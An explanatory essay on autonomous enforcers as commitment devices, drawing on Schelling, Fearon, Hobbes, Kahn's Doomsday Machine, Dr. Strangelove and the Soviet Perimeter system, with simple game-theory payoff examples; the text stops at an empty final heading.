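# Autonomous enforcers as commitment devices: forces that bind the ruler as well as the subjects

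## How giving up control can make a threat believable

A commitment device is an arrangement that someone makes now to remove or penalise a choice they would be tempted to make later. A saver might lock money away for five years, or a general might burn the bridge behind his army. A ruler is whoever has the power to order force, whether a person, a party or a government. Commitment devices are particularly useful to rulers because they govern partly by threat, and people often have good reason to doubt their threats. An enforcer is the soldier, police officer, weapon or machine that carries out those threats.

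Most enforcers wait for an order, and whoever gives the order can usually take it back. An autonomous enforcer is a machine that, once activated, decides when the conditions for using force (its trigger) have been met and acts without a further human order. If nobody can call the machine off, the ruler no longer needs to convince anyone that he would carry out his threat, because the decision is no longer his. He also cannot stand down, bargain or change course.

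### The ruler who would rather concede

Suppose a ruler forbids a general strike and threatens to break it by force. If the workers stay at their posts, he has to do almost nothing. If they strike anyway, the threat has failed at its only purpose, which was to prevent the strike, and he must decide whether shooting is now worthwhile. Force may wreck the economy, split his government and bring more people into the streets, while conceding may only mean granting a wage rise. The workers can see this as well as he can. A threat is credible if its target believes the ruler is likely enough to carry it out, and these workers have no reason to believe that.

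Some invented numbers make the problem exact. They measure how good each outcome is for each side.

| Outcome | Ruler | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects comply | 10 | 0 |
| Subjects defy, ruler concedes | 4 | 5 |
| Subjects defy, ruler uses force | −50 | −10 |

We can solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once the subjects have defied him, the ruler gets 4 if he concedes and −50 if he carries out his threat, so he concedes. The subjects foresee this. They expect 5 if they defy him and 0 if they comply, so they defy him, and he ends up with 4. Making the threat harsher, by raising the subjects' loss from 10 to 1,000, would not help him, because they do not expect him to carry it out.

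Giving the order in advance does not help either if the ruler can countermand it, meaning cancel it before anyone has carried it out. The equivalent for an autonomous enforcer is an override, a working means of stopping or redirecting it after activation. A ruler who has either power still faces the choice between 4 and −50.

### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem its classic treatment during the Cold War. The United States had taken on commitments around the world after 1945 and needed to make its threats to go to war over them believable (Reiter 2025). Schelling's interest in the problem was older and more general. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, his later recollection, traces the idea to graduate school, where he read reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself, and to the five years he then spent working on foreign-aid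 negotiations.

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He gave the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The man wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets his price because he has made every higher price worse for himself.

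People sometimes threaten to do what they would want to do anyway. Other threats, like the ruler's, involve an act that the threatener has no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself to perform it, because if the threat works he never has to carry it out. Schelling described commitment as a way of leaving the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster with the other side, a phrase he took from the law of accidents. A driver who visibly cannot stop forces the other driver to yield. A man who visibly carries explosives deters an attacker better if he has no control over them. Schelling's smaller examples include trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and lock, and agents who enter a negotiation with instructions that no one can change in time.

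Schelling also pointed out that the third party can cancel the house buyer's bet. The seller can therefore bargain with the third party instead, offering him a modest sum to cancel and threatening to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. Any commitment device should be judged by who can undo it and what it would take to persuade them.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can try to convince others that he means his threats. He can tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through. In Fearon's example, a domestic audience punishes a leader who backs down after a public threat. Or he can sink costs by taking on an expense in advance, such as mobilising troops, that he can't recover whatever happens.

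The two work differently for the ruler in the table. Suppose he spends 2 on parading his army through the capital. If the subjects then defy him, he gets 2 for conceding and −52 for using force. Both payoffs have fallen by the same amount, so he still concedes. The parade can only help if the subjects are unsure of his payoffs and take it as a sign that force would hurt him less than they had thought. Tying hands lowers only his payoff for conceding. If backing down brings a penalty of 20, he gets −16 for conceding, which is still better than −50 for using force. The penalty has to exceed 54 before he prefers force. A ruler who values his reputation at less than that cannot make this threat credible by staking his reputation on it.

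Sinking costs and tying hands are not always separate. Branislav Slantchev argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that military moves usually do both at once, and the same is true of an autonomous enforcer. Building one costs money whether or not anyone defies the ruler, and activating it ties his hands. It ties them more tightly than an angry public could, because a leader who has made a public promise can still break it and face the public's anger, while a ruler whose machine cannot be stopped has no way to back down.

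Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *Delegating Destruction*. They argue that public threats, forces on hair-trigger alert and authority handed down to junior commanders all raise the risk of nuclear use, but that in each case a person still has to decide to launch. The costs of launching do not affect a computer's decision unless someone has programmed it to account for them. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Reiter, who describes handing a commitment to a computer as perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. They accept that people still have some choice, because someone must design the system, switch it on and, if it has an override, refrain from using it.

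### Certain force and partial force

Suppose the ruler activates an enforcer that will punish any defiance and that no one can stop. The subjects now get 0 if they comply and −10 if they defy him, so they comply. Nobody gets hurt, and the ruler gets 10 instead of the 4 he got before.

This assumes that the threat always prevents defiance. Let *e* be the probability that defiance happens anyway, perhaps because the warning does not reach everyone, a faction wants bloodshed, or the ruler misjudges how much his subjects will endure. The ruler gets 10 with probability 1 − *e* and −50 with probability *e*, so his expected payoff is 10 − 60*e*. Without the machine he gets 4, so activating it is worthwhile only if *e* is below 0.10.

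The ruler can do better with a force that acts only some of the time. Let *q* be the probability that it acts when subjects defy him, and suppose that he concedes whenever it does not. Subjects who defy him can expect 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*, which is negative if *q* is above one third, so any probability above that deters them. In general, *q* must exceed the subjects' gain from unpunished defiance divided by the sum of that gain and their loss from force, which here is 5/15. Harsher force lowers this threshold. If subjects would lose 45 from force, a probability just over one in ten would be enough.

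The ruler gains from the weaker threat when deterrence fails. With *q* at one third, his payoff from a failure is −50 a third of the time and 4 the rest of the time, an average of −14. His expected payoff is then about 10 − 24*e*, which beats 4 as long as *e* is below 0.25. The weaker threat deters the same people, and the ruler can tolerate two and a half times as much error as with the stronger one.

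The structure of this example comes from Schelling (1980), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. He advised setting the probability as low as it can go while still deterring. But this result depends heavily on an assumption he called "somewhat special", that *e* stays the same whatever the size of the threat. That would be true if people came in two kinds, like burglars who steal for money and always respond to the odds, and burglars who steal for fun and never do. If they vary by degrees, a smaller chance of punishment deters fewer of them. In this example, partial force beats certain force only if its failure rate is less than two and a half times as high. If certain force fails 5 per cent of the time and partial force fails 15 per cent of the time, the ruler gets 7 from certain force and 6.4 from partial force.

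Machines can also fire when nobody has defied the ruler, a risk Schelling compared to a watchdog that bites passers-by. When defiance is certain to trigger force, the ruler's payoff depends only on the total chance that the machine fires, so the limit of one in ten applies to false alarms and real defiance combined.

### Leaving something to chance

A ruler cannot convince his subjects that there is a one-in-three chance he will shoot just by announcing it. If he says he may shoot, he admits that the decision is still his, and his subjects already know how he will decide. The threat is believable only if the uncertainty comes from something he does not control.

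Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", meaning one that creates a risk of disaster the threatener does not fully control. In his example, one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip us both over," and the other does not believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip, the other has reason to worry. Schelling thought that much of the pressure in Cold War crises worked this way. A small war between great powers could frighten both even if neither would choose a large one, because neither could be sure of keeping it small. He compared the brink of war to a slope where a person may slip despite his best efforts and pull down anyone roped to him.

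Schelling's purest example is a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and on one result the box sets off total war. Its owner tells the Russians the odds and shows them that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it. In a footnote, Schelling added that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, because the other side then has less reason to hold out hoping the owner will lose his nerve.

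The box was meant for compellence, which is threatening in order to bring about an action, rather than deterrence, which is threatening in order to prevent one. A deterrent can sit idle until someone does what it forbids, so an excessive threat may be unnecessary without being dangerous. A compellent threat often has to start causing harm or creating risk before the other side acts. A box certain to go off on the first day would destroy both parties before anyone could comply. If the chance is 1 per cent a week, the other side has time to give way, although the accumulated risk reaches nearly 10 per cent after ten weeks.

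*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022), by Pauly and McDermott, disputes this part of the theory, which it says "discounts humans". An accident or a false warning may happen by chance, but a leader must still choose to respond with nuclear weapons, and a rational leader would not. The paper cites Robert Powell, who had argued that if the last step always requires an irrational act, chance has no role. Pauly and McDermott answer that the risk is real but comes from leaders who are still in charge. Real leaders get angry, misjudge their opponents and want revenge, so the other side can never be sure what they will do.

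If Pauly and McDermott are right, a ruler can frighten his opponents without any machine, provided they think he might lose control of himself. A calm and calculating ruler does not have this advantage. Pauly and McDermott make an exception for "a preexisting doomsday machine", the device Herman Kahn imagined, because no one has to choose to take the last step.

Another difficulty is that in a real crisis neither side knows *q*, which the example lets the ruler set at a third. Even a good record may be weak evidence of its value. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* (2023), argues that leaders had much less control over Cold War deterrence than the usual accounts suggest, and that the outcome depended partly on luck. When a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles in September 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the report up as an attack,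 but Weiner writes that another officer probably would have.

### Soldiers who may refuse

Petrov's case also bears on a second doubt about threats. Even if the ruler is determined to carry one out, his human enforcers may not obey. Soldiers facing a crowd may have relatives in it, think the order is wrong, or expect to stand trial if the government falls. Each also has to guess what the others will do, since nobody wants to be the only one who fired.

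The subjects care only about the chance that force will be used. If the ruler is certain to give the order but they think the soldiers are only 30 per cent likely to obey, they expect 5 − 15 × 0.3, or 0.5, from defying him. That is better than nothing, so they defy him. Smaller doubts about the ruler and the soldiers can combine to the same effect. If the subjects think he is 60 per cent likely to give the order and the soldiers are then 50 per cent likely to obey it, the chance of force is again 30 per cent.

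Pre-delegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use force without a new order from the top, solves only part of this problem. It takes the final decision away from a ruler who might flinch, but subordinates can still refuse to act, or act when the ruler would rather they did not. Pauly and McDermott list the control of others among the sources of nuclear risk, mentioning the American U-2 aircraft shot down over Cuba in 1962 without Moscow's permission. An autonomous enforcer lacks human reasons to refuse, such as relatives in the crowd or fear of a trial. If it works, it removes doubt about both the ruler's will and the enforcer's obedience.

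An override brings back the second of those doubts. If subjects defy a ruler who has one, he will use it, because he prefers 4 to −50. Subjects who know this will defy him. If they only suspect that he has one, the threat fails once they put the chance of a working override above two-thirds, because the chance of force is then below one third.

The subjects have good reason to suspect a secret override. If a ruler had one and his subjects believed he didn't, he would get 10 when deterrence worked and 4 when it failed, for an expected payoff of 10 − 6*e*, where *e* is the chance that deterrence fails. Without an override, his expected payoff is 10 − 60*e*. Every ruler would therefore like to have one, and every subject can work that out. It is also hard to see how a ruler could prove that he has none, since demonstrating that the machine fires doesn't rule out a hidden code that stops it.

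### What has to be true for the threat to work

An autonomous enforcer can succeed as a commitment device only if its target knows about it, believes that no one can stop it, and can avoid triggering it by complying.

Subjects must first know about the machine, because it deters them only by changing what they expect. Schelling called a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. In the example, a ruler who activates the machine in secret still faces defiance because the subjects expect him to concede. He then gets −50 when he could have had 4. People can also guard against threats by making themselves hard to reach. Schelling noted that a kidnapper who cannot communicate with the family has no use for his threat.

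A threat can have some effect even if the target only partly believes it. Schwartz and Horowitz require only that the target give some weight to the claim that the machine exists and is running, and they suggest that a ruler can strengthen that belief with a test, a public statement or a private message. How strong the belief must be for the threat to work depends on the stakes. In the example, the subjects must put the chance of force above one third.

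The last condition matters because subjects compare the consequences of defying and complying, and a machine that also fires on the obedient makes obedience less attractive. If it fires on them with probability *f*, the probability of force after defiance must exceed (1 + 2*f*)/3 to deter people, rather than one third. With a false-alarm rate of one in ten, it must exceed 40 per cent. If the machine is just as likely to fire on people who comply as on people who defy, no probability will deter anyone. Deterrence also fails when people cannot comply, either because the trigger is so vague that nobody can tell what would set it off or because the crowd has no time to disperse.

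### Hobbes's sovereign and the machine

Long before game theory, Thomas Hobbes gave a general reason why a ruler cannot bind himself. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that the sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the civil laws. The sovereign can make and repeal laws, so he can free himself from any law that troubles him whenever he pleases, and someone who can be free when he likes is already free. Hobbes concluded that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because "he that can bind, can release".

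The argument explains the ruler's trouble in the example rather well. If he decrees that he must use force against every strike, everybody knows that he will repeal the decree and concede when a strike comes. The argument applies equally to his promises, since he can repeal a law that protects his subjects as easily as one that threatens them.

An autonomous enforcer that cannot be recalled would be an exception, because the argument depends on the ruler keeping the power to release himself. Once he has activated the machine, he cannot stop it. Even if he repeals the decree and publicly announces the repeal, the machine will still act on the old trigger. Schelling's house buyer could be released by a third party, whom the seller might bribe, and Hobbes's sovereign can release himself, but nobody can release a ruler who has activated such a machine.

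Hobbes could reply that he meant bound by obligation, whereas the machine only makes one outcome physically unavoidable, as a burned bridge does. That seems right, but the distinction hardly matters for making a threat, because the subjects only need to believe that force will come, whether or not they think the ruler has a duty to use it.

Hobbes held that the legislator is the one whose authority keeps the laws in force now, whoever first made them. If the ruler repeals his ban on strikes and the machine goes on shooting strikers, then on Hobbes's account it is no longer enforcing a law, because the strikers aren't breaking one.

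## The Doomsday Machine: Herman Kahn's thought experiment

Herman Kahn was a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he imagined the most extreme form of a threat that nobody can call off. The Doomsday Machine, as he called it, would cost about $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. Its builders would put it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer, which would receive signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the machine off.

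Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes the machine as a way of dramatising the then-orthodox view that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total. Kahn, who was not proposing to build it, also used it to test how strategists judged weapons. If a device that nobody would buy came out best by their usual standards, those standards must have left something out.

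### Six demands on a deterrent

According to the book, a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable (Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, an article that follows the book closely, Kahn (1960) judged that the Doomsday Machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five criteria.

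The Doomsday Machine is obviously frightening. Kahn used "inexorable" to mean that neither an enemy attack nor a change of heart would prevent the punishment. An attacker could not destroy the machine first, because the signal to set it off would travel faster than the blast. It would also have little to do after an attack, whereas bombers and missiles would need split-second coordination in a ruined country. Nobody operating it could relent out of pity or give in to enemy threats. The machine therefore removes both doubts that troubled the ruler facing a strike: whether he would give the order and whether anyone would obey it.

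The Doomsday Machine is persuasive because anybody can understand what it does, and it is cheap compared with what the superpowers were already spending. Kahn thought a simple machine with very few buttons should go off by mistake less often than a complicated force of submarines, missiles and airborne bombers. He still considered the risk too high to accept, given what a mistake would do.

Kahn objected that the Doomsday Machine was not controllable enough. "A failure will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically," he wrote. To separate these two objections, he imagined the same weapon without the computer, reliably under the control of decision-makers. He rejected that version too, arguing that no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world, so an override would not have made the Doomsday Machine acceptable to him.

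### The price of one failure

Kahn thought that the United States and its allies could reluctantly contemplate a war that killed one or two hundred million people, partly because they considered it a remote possibility. The Doomsday Machine would have killed all three billion people then alive. If we take 150 million as the toll of an ordinary nuclear war, a failure of the machine would be twenty times as deadly. The machine would therefore have to cut the annual chance of failure from, say, 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent to keep the expected number of deaths the same. Even then, over fifty years it would have about a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity.

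Kahn thought the number of people a deterrent could kill if it failed mattered in its own right, in addition to expected deaths. He argued that people who fully expected deterrence to work might still refuse a more reliable system that put ten times as many lives at risk, and would seriously consider a "lower quality" deterrent whose failure they could survive. He thought most decision-makers would sooner surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy a Doomsday Machine. In two years of briefings, he found that almost everyone rejected it except some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who had concentrated only on making deterrence as effective as possible.

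Kahn was less sure about countries with little to lose. A rich but desperate state, like Germany in 1933, might build the machine to protect itself from attack and then bully its neighbours. He also imagined such a state cooling the earth by five degrees a year, using a process that only it could reverse. The state would use an automatic weapon for deterrence but keep control of the cooling, which it would use for compellence, so that it could stop once its victims gave way.

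Kahn's argument about the size of the disaster does not apply to every autonomous enforcer. A machine that guards a palace with rifles might kill hundreds of people by mistake, but the ruler and most of his subjects would survive. Anyone who objects to that machine has to rely on the other argument, that nobody can intervene once it has started.

### A criminal code for the Soviet Union

The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, another of Kahn's devices, comes closer to a machine for governing people. He imagined the United States using it to deter acts short of a direct attack. Washington would write a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing in great detail everything the Soviets must not do. It would supply the machine's computer with information about world affairs and announce that the machine would destroy the world if the computer detected any violation.

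Kahn thought it would be impossible to draw a useful, unambiguous line for the Doomsday Machine across so many situations, and that the first difference in interpretation would blow up the world. He therefore did not think the machine solved every problem of deterrence, though he remarked that some people might. Two governments can argue over whether a border skirmish counts as an invasion, and one can apologise, but a computer applies its programmers' definition even to cases they never thought of.

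This objection applies to small weapons as well as large ones. A ruler who wants a machine to suppress strikes has to define a strike, and sooner or later the machine will treat a funeral procession or a bread queue as one. Its mistakes will do less harm than those of Kahn's machine. But if the ruler cannot stop the machine, he cannot correct the definition either, so it will keep making the same mistakes.

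### The secret machine in *Dr. Strangelove*

In an account published by WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, says Stanley Kubrick took the name and concept of the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) from Kahn. In the film, a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. The Soviets have already switched on a Doomsday Machine but haven't told anyone, because their premier was saving the announcement for a party congress a few days later. Once the Americans learn of the machine, they try desperately to stop the bombers, but one gets through and its bomb sets the machine off.

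The president's reaction suggests the threat would have worked on him if he had known about it in time. He would also have had a strong reason to make sure no commander could launch an attack alone. The Soviets kept the machine secret, so they lost the precautions a frightened enemy would have taken and still ran the full risk of an accident.

A government has good reason to keep such a machine secret until it is finished. Kahn noted that many people would regard building one as the greatest provocation short of an attack, and some would think it worse than an attack. If a government announces its plans too early, the other side may bomb the building site. The government can still avoid the film's disaster by announcing the finished machine before switching it on. The Soviet Union later built a real retaliation system, called Perimeter, and faced the same choice about what to reveal.

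### The hidden override

It is much easier to prove that a machine exists than to prove that nobody can stop it. The strike example showed why every ruler would like to keep an override while denying that he has one. His opponents will therefore want evidence that he has no override, and he can give them very little.

An owner can prove that an override exists by using it once, but an inspector can confirm that there is none only by ruling out every way of stopping the machine. An override might be a password in the software or a radio receiver in the casing. The owner might also be able to stop the machine without touching the computer, by feeding its sensors false readings so that it never detects the trigger or by having a technician disable the weapons. The inspector would also have to come back after every repair.

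Kahn was pessimistic about inspection even for nuclear bombs, which are much harder to hide than a password. In the extracts Wohlstetter collects, Kahn says that a nuclear power could easily hide hundreds of bombs. He adds that a cheat knows everything the inspectors knew when they signed the agreement and can also use anything discovered since.

An inspection thorough enough to rule out an override would also show the enemy how the sensors recognise an attack and how signals reach the weapons, which he would need to know to disable the machine. If he could disable it, he would have no reason to fear it. An honest owner therefore has a good reason to refuse a full inspection, which gives a dishonest owner a believable excuse to refuse one too. A neutral inspector might help, but both sides would have to trust him, and the owner could alter the machine after he left.

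The harsher the punishment, the more people can doubt a threat and still be deterred by it. The strikers would defy the ruler once they put the chance of an override above two-thirds. A calculating enemy facing Kahn's machine could lose so much that he would have to be almost certain of an override before he took the risk. Much less doubt would undermine a threat made with ordinary weapons.

Suspicion harms a ruler most when he really has no override. If doubts about the machine lead subjects to defy him one time in five, his average payoff is −2, compared with 4 if he had no machine. A ruler with a secret override would average 8.8 against the same subjects.

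Formal work on bargaining also suggests that doubtful commitments are worth less. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur models two parties who try to commit before negotiating, when it is quite uncertain whether either will end up bound or free to compromise. As their power to commit shrinks towards zero, the results approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of how two parties divide a gain when neither can commit in advance.

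A ruler might try to make his threat credible by letting the machine fire. In the strike example, if he has an override and doesn't use it, he gives up 54, the difference between conceding and using force. If this convinces his subjects, he gets 10 instead of 4 each time they comply, so he comes out ahead after more than nine further rounds. A ruler who expects a long reign might therefore let the machine fire even if he could stop it. His subjects still could not tell whether he had an override, but they would have good reason to fear him either way. The owner of a Doomsday Machine cannot build a reputation this way, because firing it would leave no one alive to convince.

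### When both sides commit

Kahn expected the Soviets to respond to an American criminal code by rushing to build their own machine, with each government racing to publish its rules first. The two sets of rules would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

Kahn explained the danger using the game of chicken, which he borrowed from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who badly wants to win should commit himself irrevocably to going straight ahead, but if both do so they crash. Kahn called this the "rationality of irrationality", because it can be rational to make a commitment that would be irrational to carry out. He warned that two countries could end up at war this way over an issue that neither thought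 worth a war.

Suppose two governments, A and B, dispute the income from a strait, which is worth 10. If neither has a machine, they split it equally. Either can build a machine that will fight unless its owner gets 7, leaving 3 for the other side. If both build one, they fight and the strait becomes worthless. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B has no machine | B has a machine |
|---|---|---|
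| **A has no machine** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **A has a machine** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

A wants a machine if B has none, because A then gets 7 instead of 5. If B has one, A would rather go without and get 3 than fight and get 0. B is in the same position. If they have to decide at the same time and each expects the other to hold back, both build machines and get 0.

These machines cannot be stopped, whereas the bargainers in economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model can abandon their commitments if they accept a loss. Each makes a demand, and if the demands are incompatible, each learns privately what he would lose by backing down and then decides whether to do so. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's finding that negotiations can break down and that, when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. (In an equilibrium,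 neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.) This is surprising, since one might expect people who can usually back down with little loss to avoid a breakdown.

A simplified version of the strait dispute shows how it can happen. Suppose that only 5 per cent of machines are truly unstoppable and that the rest have a secret override that costs nothing to use. Each government knows which kind it has but not which kind its rival has. If both use their overrides, they split the income equally. A government with an override then faces this choice:

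- If it uses the override, it gets 5 when its rival also backs down and 3 when its rival does not.
- If it holds out, it gets 7 when its rival backs down and 0 when its rival does not.

A government does better by backing down only if its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to hold out. If the governments behave alike and neither has reason to expect the other to give way first, the chance of holding out settles at 40 per cent, because below that figure every government with an override would hold out and above it every government with one would back down. Both hold out, and so fight, 16 per cent of the time. In nearly all of those fights, at least one government could have stopped its machine.

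When both governments build machines, each gets 4.2 on average, less than the 5 each would get if neither built one. But if we assume that a government known to have no machine would give way to a rival that had one and get only 3, both will build.

If 80 per cent of machines were unstoppable, a government that built one against an armed rival could expect a payoff of only 1.8, compared with 3 if it went without. One side could therefore have a machine and the other could give way without a fight. In this example, weak commitments are dangerous because both sides think the risk of trying one is acceptable.

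### Committing first

One reply is that the two sides need not commit at the same moment. If A's machine is already running and B knows that nobody can stop it, B gets 3 by giving way or 0 by building its own, so B gives way and A gets 7. Kahn accepted this reasoning and wrote that a side that convinces the other of its commitment must win. Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate the point with a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car, which works only if the other driver sees it and can still steer.

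Those conditions may be hard to meet with machines that take years to build. B is likely to notice A's project and start its own, and B may switch on its machine before hearing that A's is already running. Each could then claim to have gone first, and neither could give way unless they had made their commitments depend on each other's programs.

B may also refuse to let A win the race. Kahn thought the United States would probably take desperate measures rather than submit to Soviet blackmail with a Doomsday Machine. Those measures could include attacking before the machine was ready. Even if a government published its rules first and others believed it, it would still have to live with the ambiguities in its own code.

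A can improve its chances by asking for less. If A uses its machine to demand 6 instead of 7, B has 4 to lose by fighting and less reason to feel humiliated. Kahn complained that Russell's version of chicken ignored this part of politics. Most bargains offer something to both parties, he wrote, and a major purpose of diplomacy is to prevent crises that can end only in one side's total and humiliating defeat.

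## Perimeter: the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership

Perimeter is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an enemy has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand. Development began in 1974, the system entered service in 1985, and Russia still operates it. It is probably the closest any government has come to building Kahn's machine, but its purpose was narrower. Experts disagree about how much of the process it left to people. Moscow has published so little that most accounts rely on interviews with people who designed or ran it.

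### An order that only a few people could give

Soviet planners intended to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever survived. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces this strategy to a government commission of the late 1960s. Launching on warning was hardly an alternative, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to detect missiles in time.

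Only the top Soviet leadership could order a launch, so an attack that killed a handful of people in Moscow might leave thousands of warheads with nobody authorized to launch them. Successive US presidents dealt with the same problem by giving some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, a practice called pre-delegation. Blair (2014), an American specialist on nuclear command, writes that this was unacceptable in a Soviet political culture of central control, and that the Soviets automated retaliation instead. Leaders who feared giving their generals such independent power had reason to prefer an automated system.

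Even a surviving leader might not give the order. During an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that a hypothetical American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that this was definitely an exercise. The story appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

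Some commanders also feared that the operators who would have to carry out the order might have "pangs of conscience", and they pushed for a design run by computer. This account comes from *The Dead Hand*, a history by the American reporter David Hoffman, as summarized by Kirkus Reviews. The Soviet military therefore had both doubts that weakened the ruler's threat against the strikers.

### From activation to launch

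The main accounts describe five steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership issues a "preliminary command". In peacetime, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connects the system. It also authorises a reserve command post to launch later if certain conditions hold.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory by measuring ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure.
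3. Equipment checks whether the leadership and the General Staff, the top military command, are still in contact. Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, told *Wired* magazine that if they are, and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody is still alive to decide.
4. If contact has gone, authority to launch passes to officers in a deep bunker.
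5. Command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes to the missile fields below.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the rockets can transmit for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed a test of the system from interviews with its designers and operators. On 13 November 1984, the General Staff sent an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which relayed it from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, but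 the test seemed unremarkable at the time.

While the leaders remained in touch, they could still choose not to retaliate. Podvig writes that they might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. The command system also normally prevented a leader from ordering a launch until the early-warning system had reported an attack. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers to generate the warning signal by hand.

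### How much the system left to people

Experts largely agree that once the order goes out, machinery carries it to the missiles, perhaps without any involvement from crews in the field. They disagree about whether the officers in the bunker decide to send the order or merely follow a procedure.

In 1993, Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. He later called the system semi-automatic. Hoffman says three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Hoffman described a continuing debate about these officers. Some people expect soldiers drilled to follow orders to act mechanically, so that their presence would make little difference.

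Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another in the interviews collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a system existed that would launch all the missiles automatically once the leadership switched it on in a crisis. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that Dead Hand was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered automatic triggers and found them too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who helped to run a missile research institute, said that designers produced an automatic version but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had advised against a system very like the one he later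 said existed. Korobushin may have been describing only the stages that follow the order.

According to the 2001 chapter, the rejected version would have let the leader activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would have launched. This would have guaranteed retaliation if he died and still let him cancel after a false alarm. The planners gave it up because they could not be certain that a stop order would work.

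Soviet planners considered a system that the leader could override only for a limited time. Normally a leader has to act to start a nuclear war, but under this plan he would have had to act to prevent one, and a broken cable could have kept him from doing so. Schelling's negotiators gain strength from instructions that nobody can change in time. The Soviet planners judged the same feature too dangerous in a nuclear weapon.

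The evidence favours accounts in which Perimeter needed a human decision to launch. Podvig, who draws on Soviet documents as well as interviews, concludes that the command system never operated in the automatic mode and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. He also says that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have had. If he is right, Perimeter is closer to an unusually restricted form of pre-delegation than to an autonomous enforcer. An American general with delegated authority could misjudge whether the conditions for using it had arisen, whereas the Soviet officers could launch only if the leadership had activated the system, the sensors had detected explosions and the lines to Moscow had gone dead.

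### A threat nobody announced

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, as the Soviet government does with its machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, so it was wasted as a threat. Some Soviet officials saw the problem. Podvig reports that documents from the 1980s discuss activating the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary about it, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support. Activating the mode publicly would also have been dangerous, because an enemy can easily take preparations for retaliation as preparations for attack. Washington might not have believed the announcement, since Moscow's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism.

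Perimeter may have influenced American policy even though the Soviet Union kept it secret and never used it to make a threat. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, write that the United States learned of the system and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.

### Time to wait

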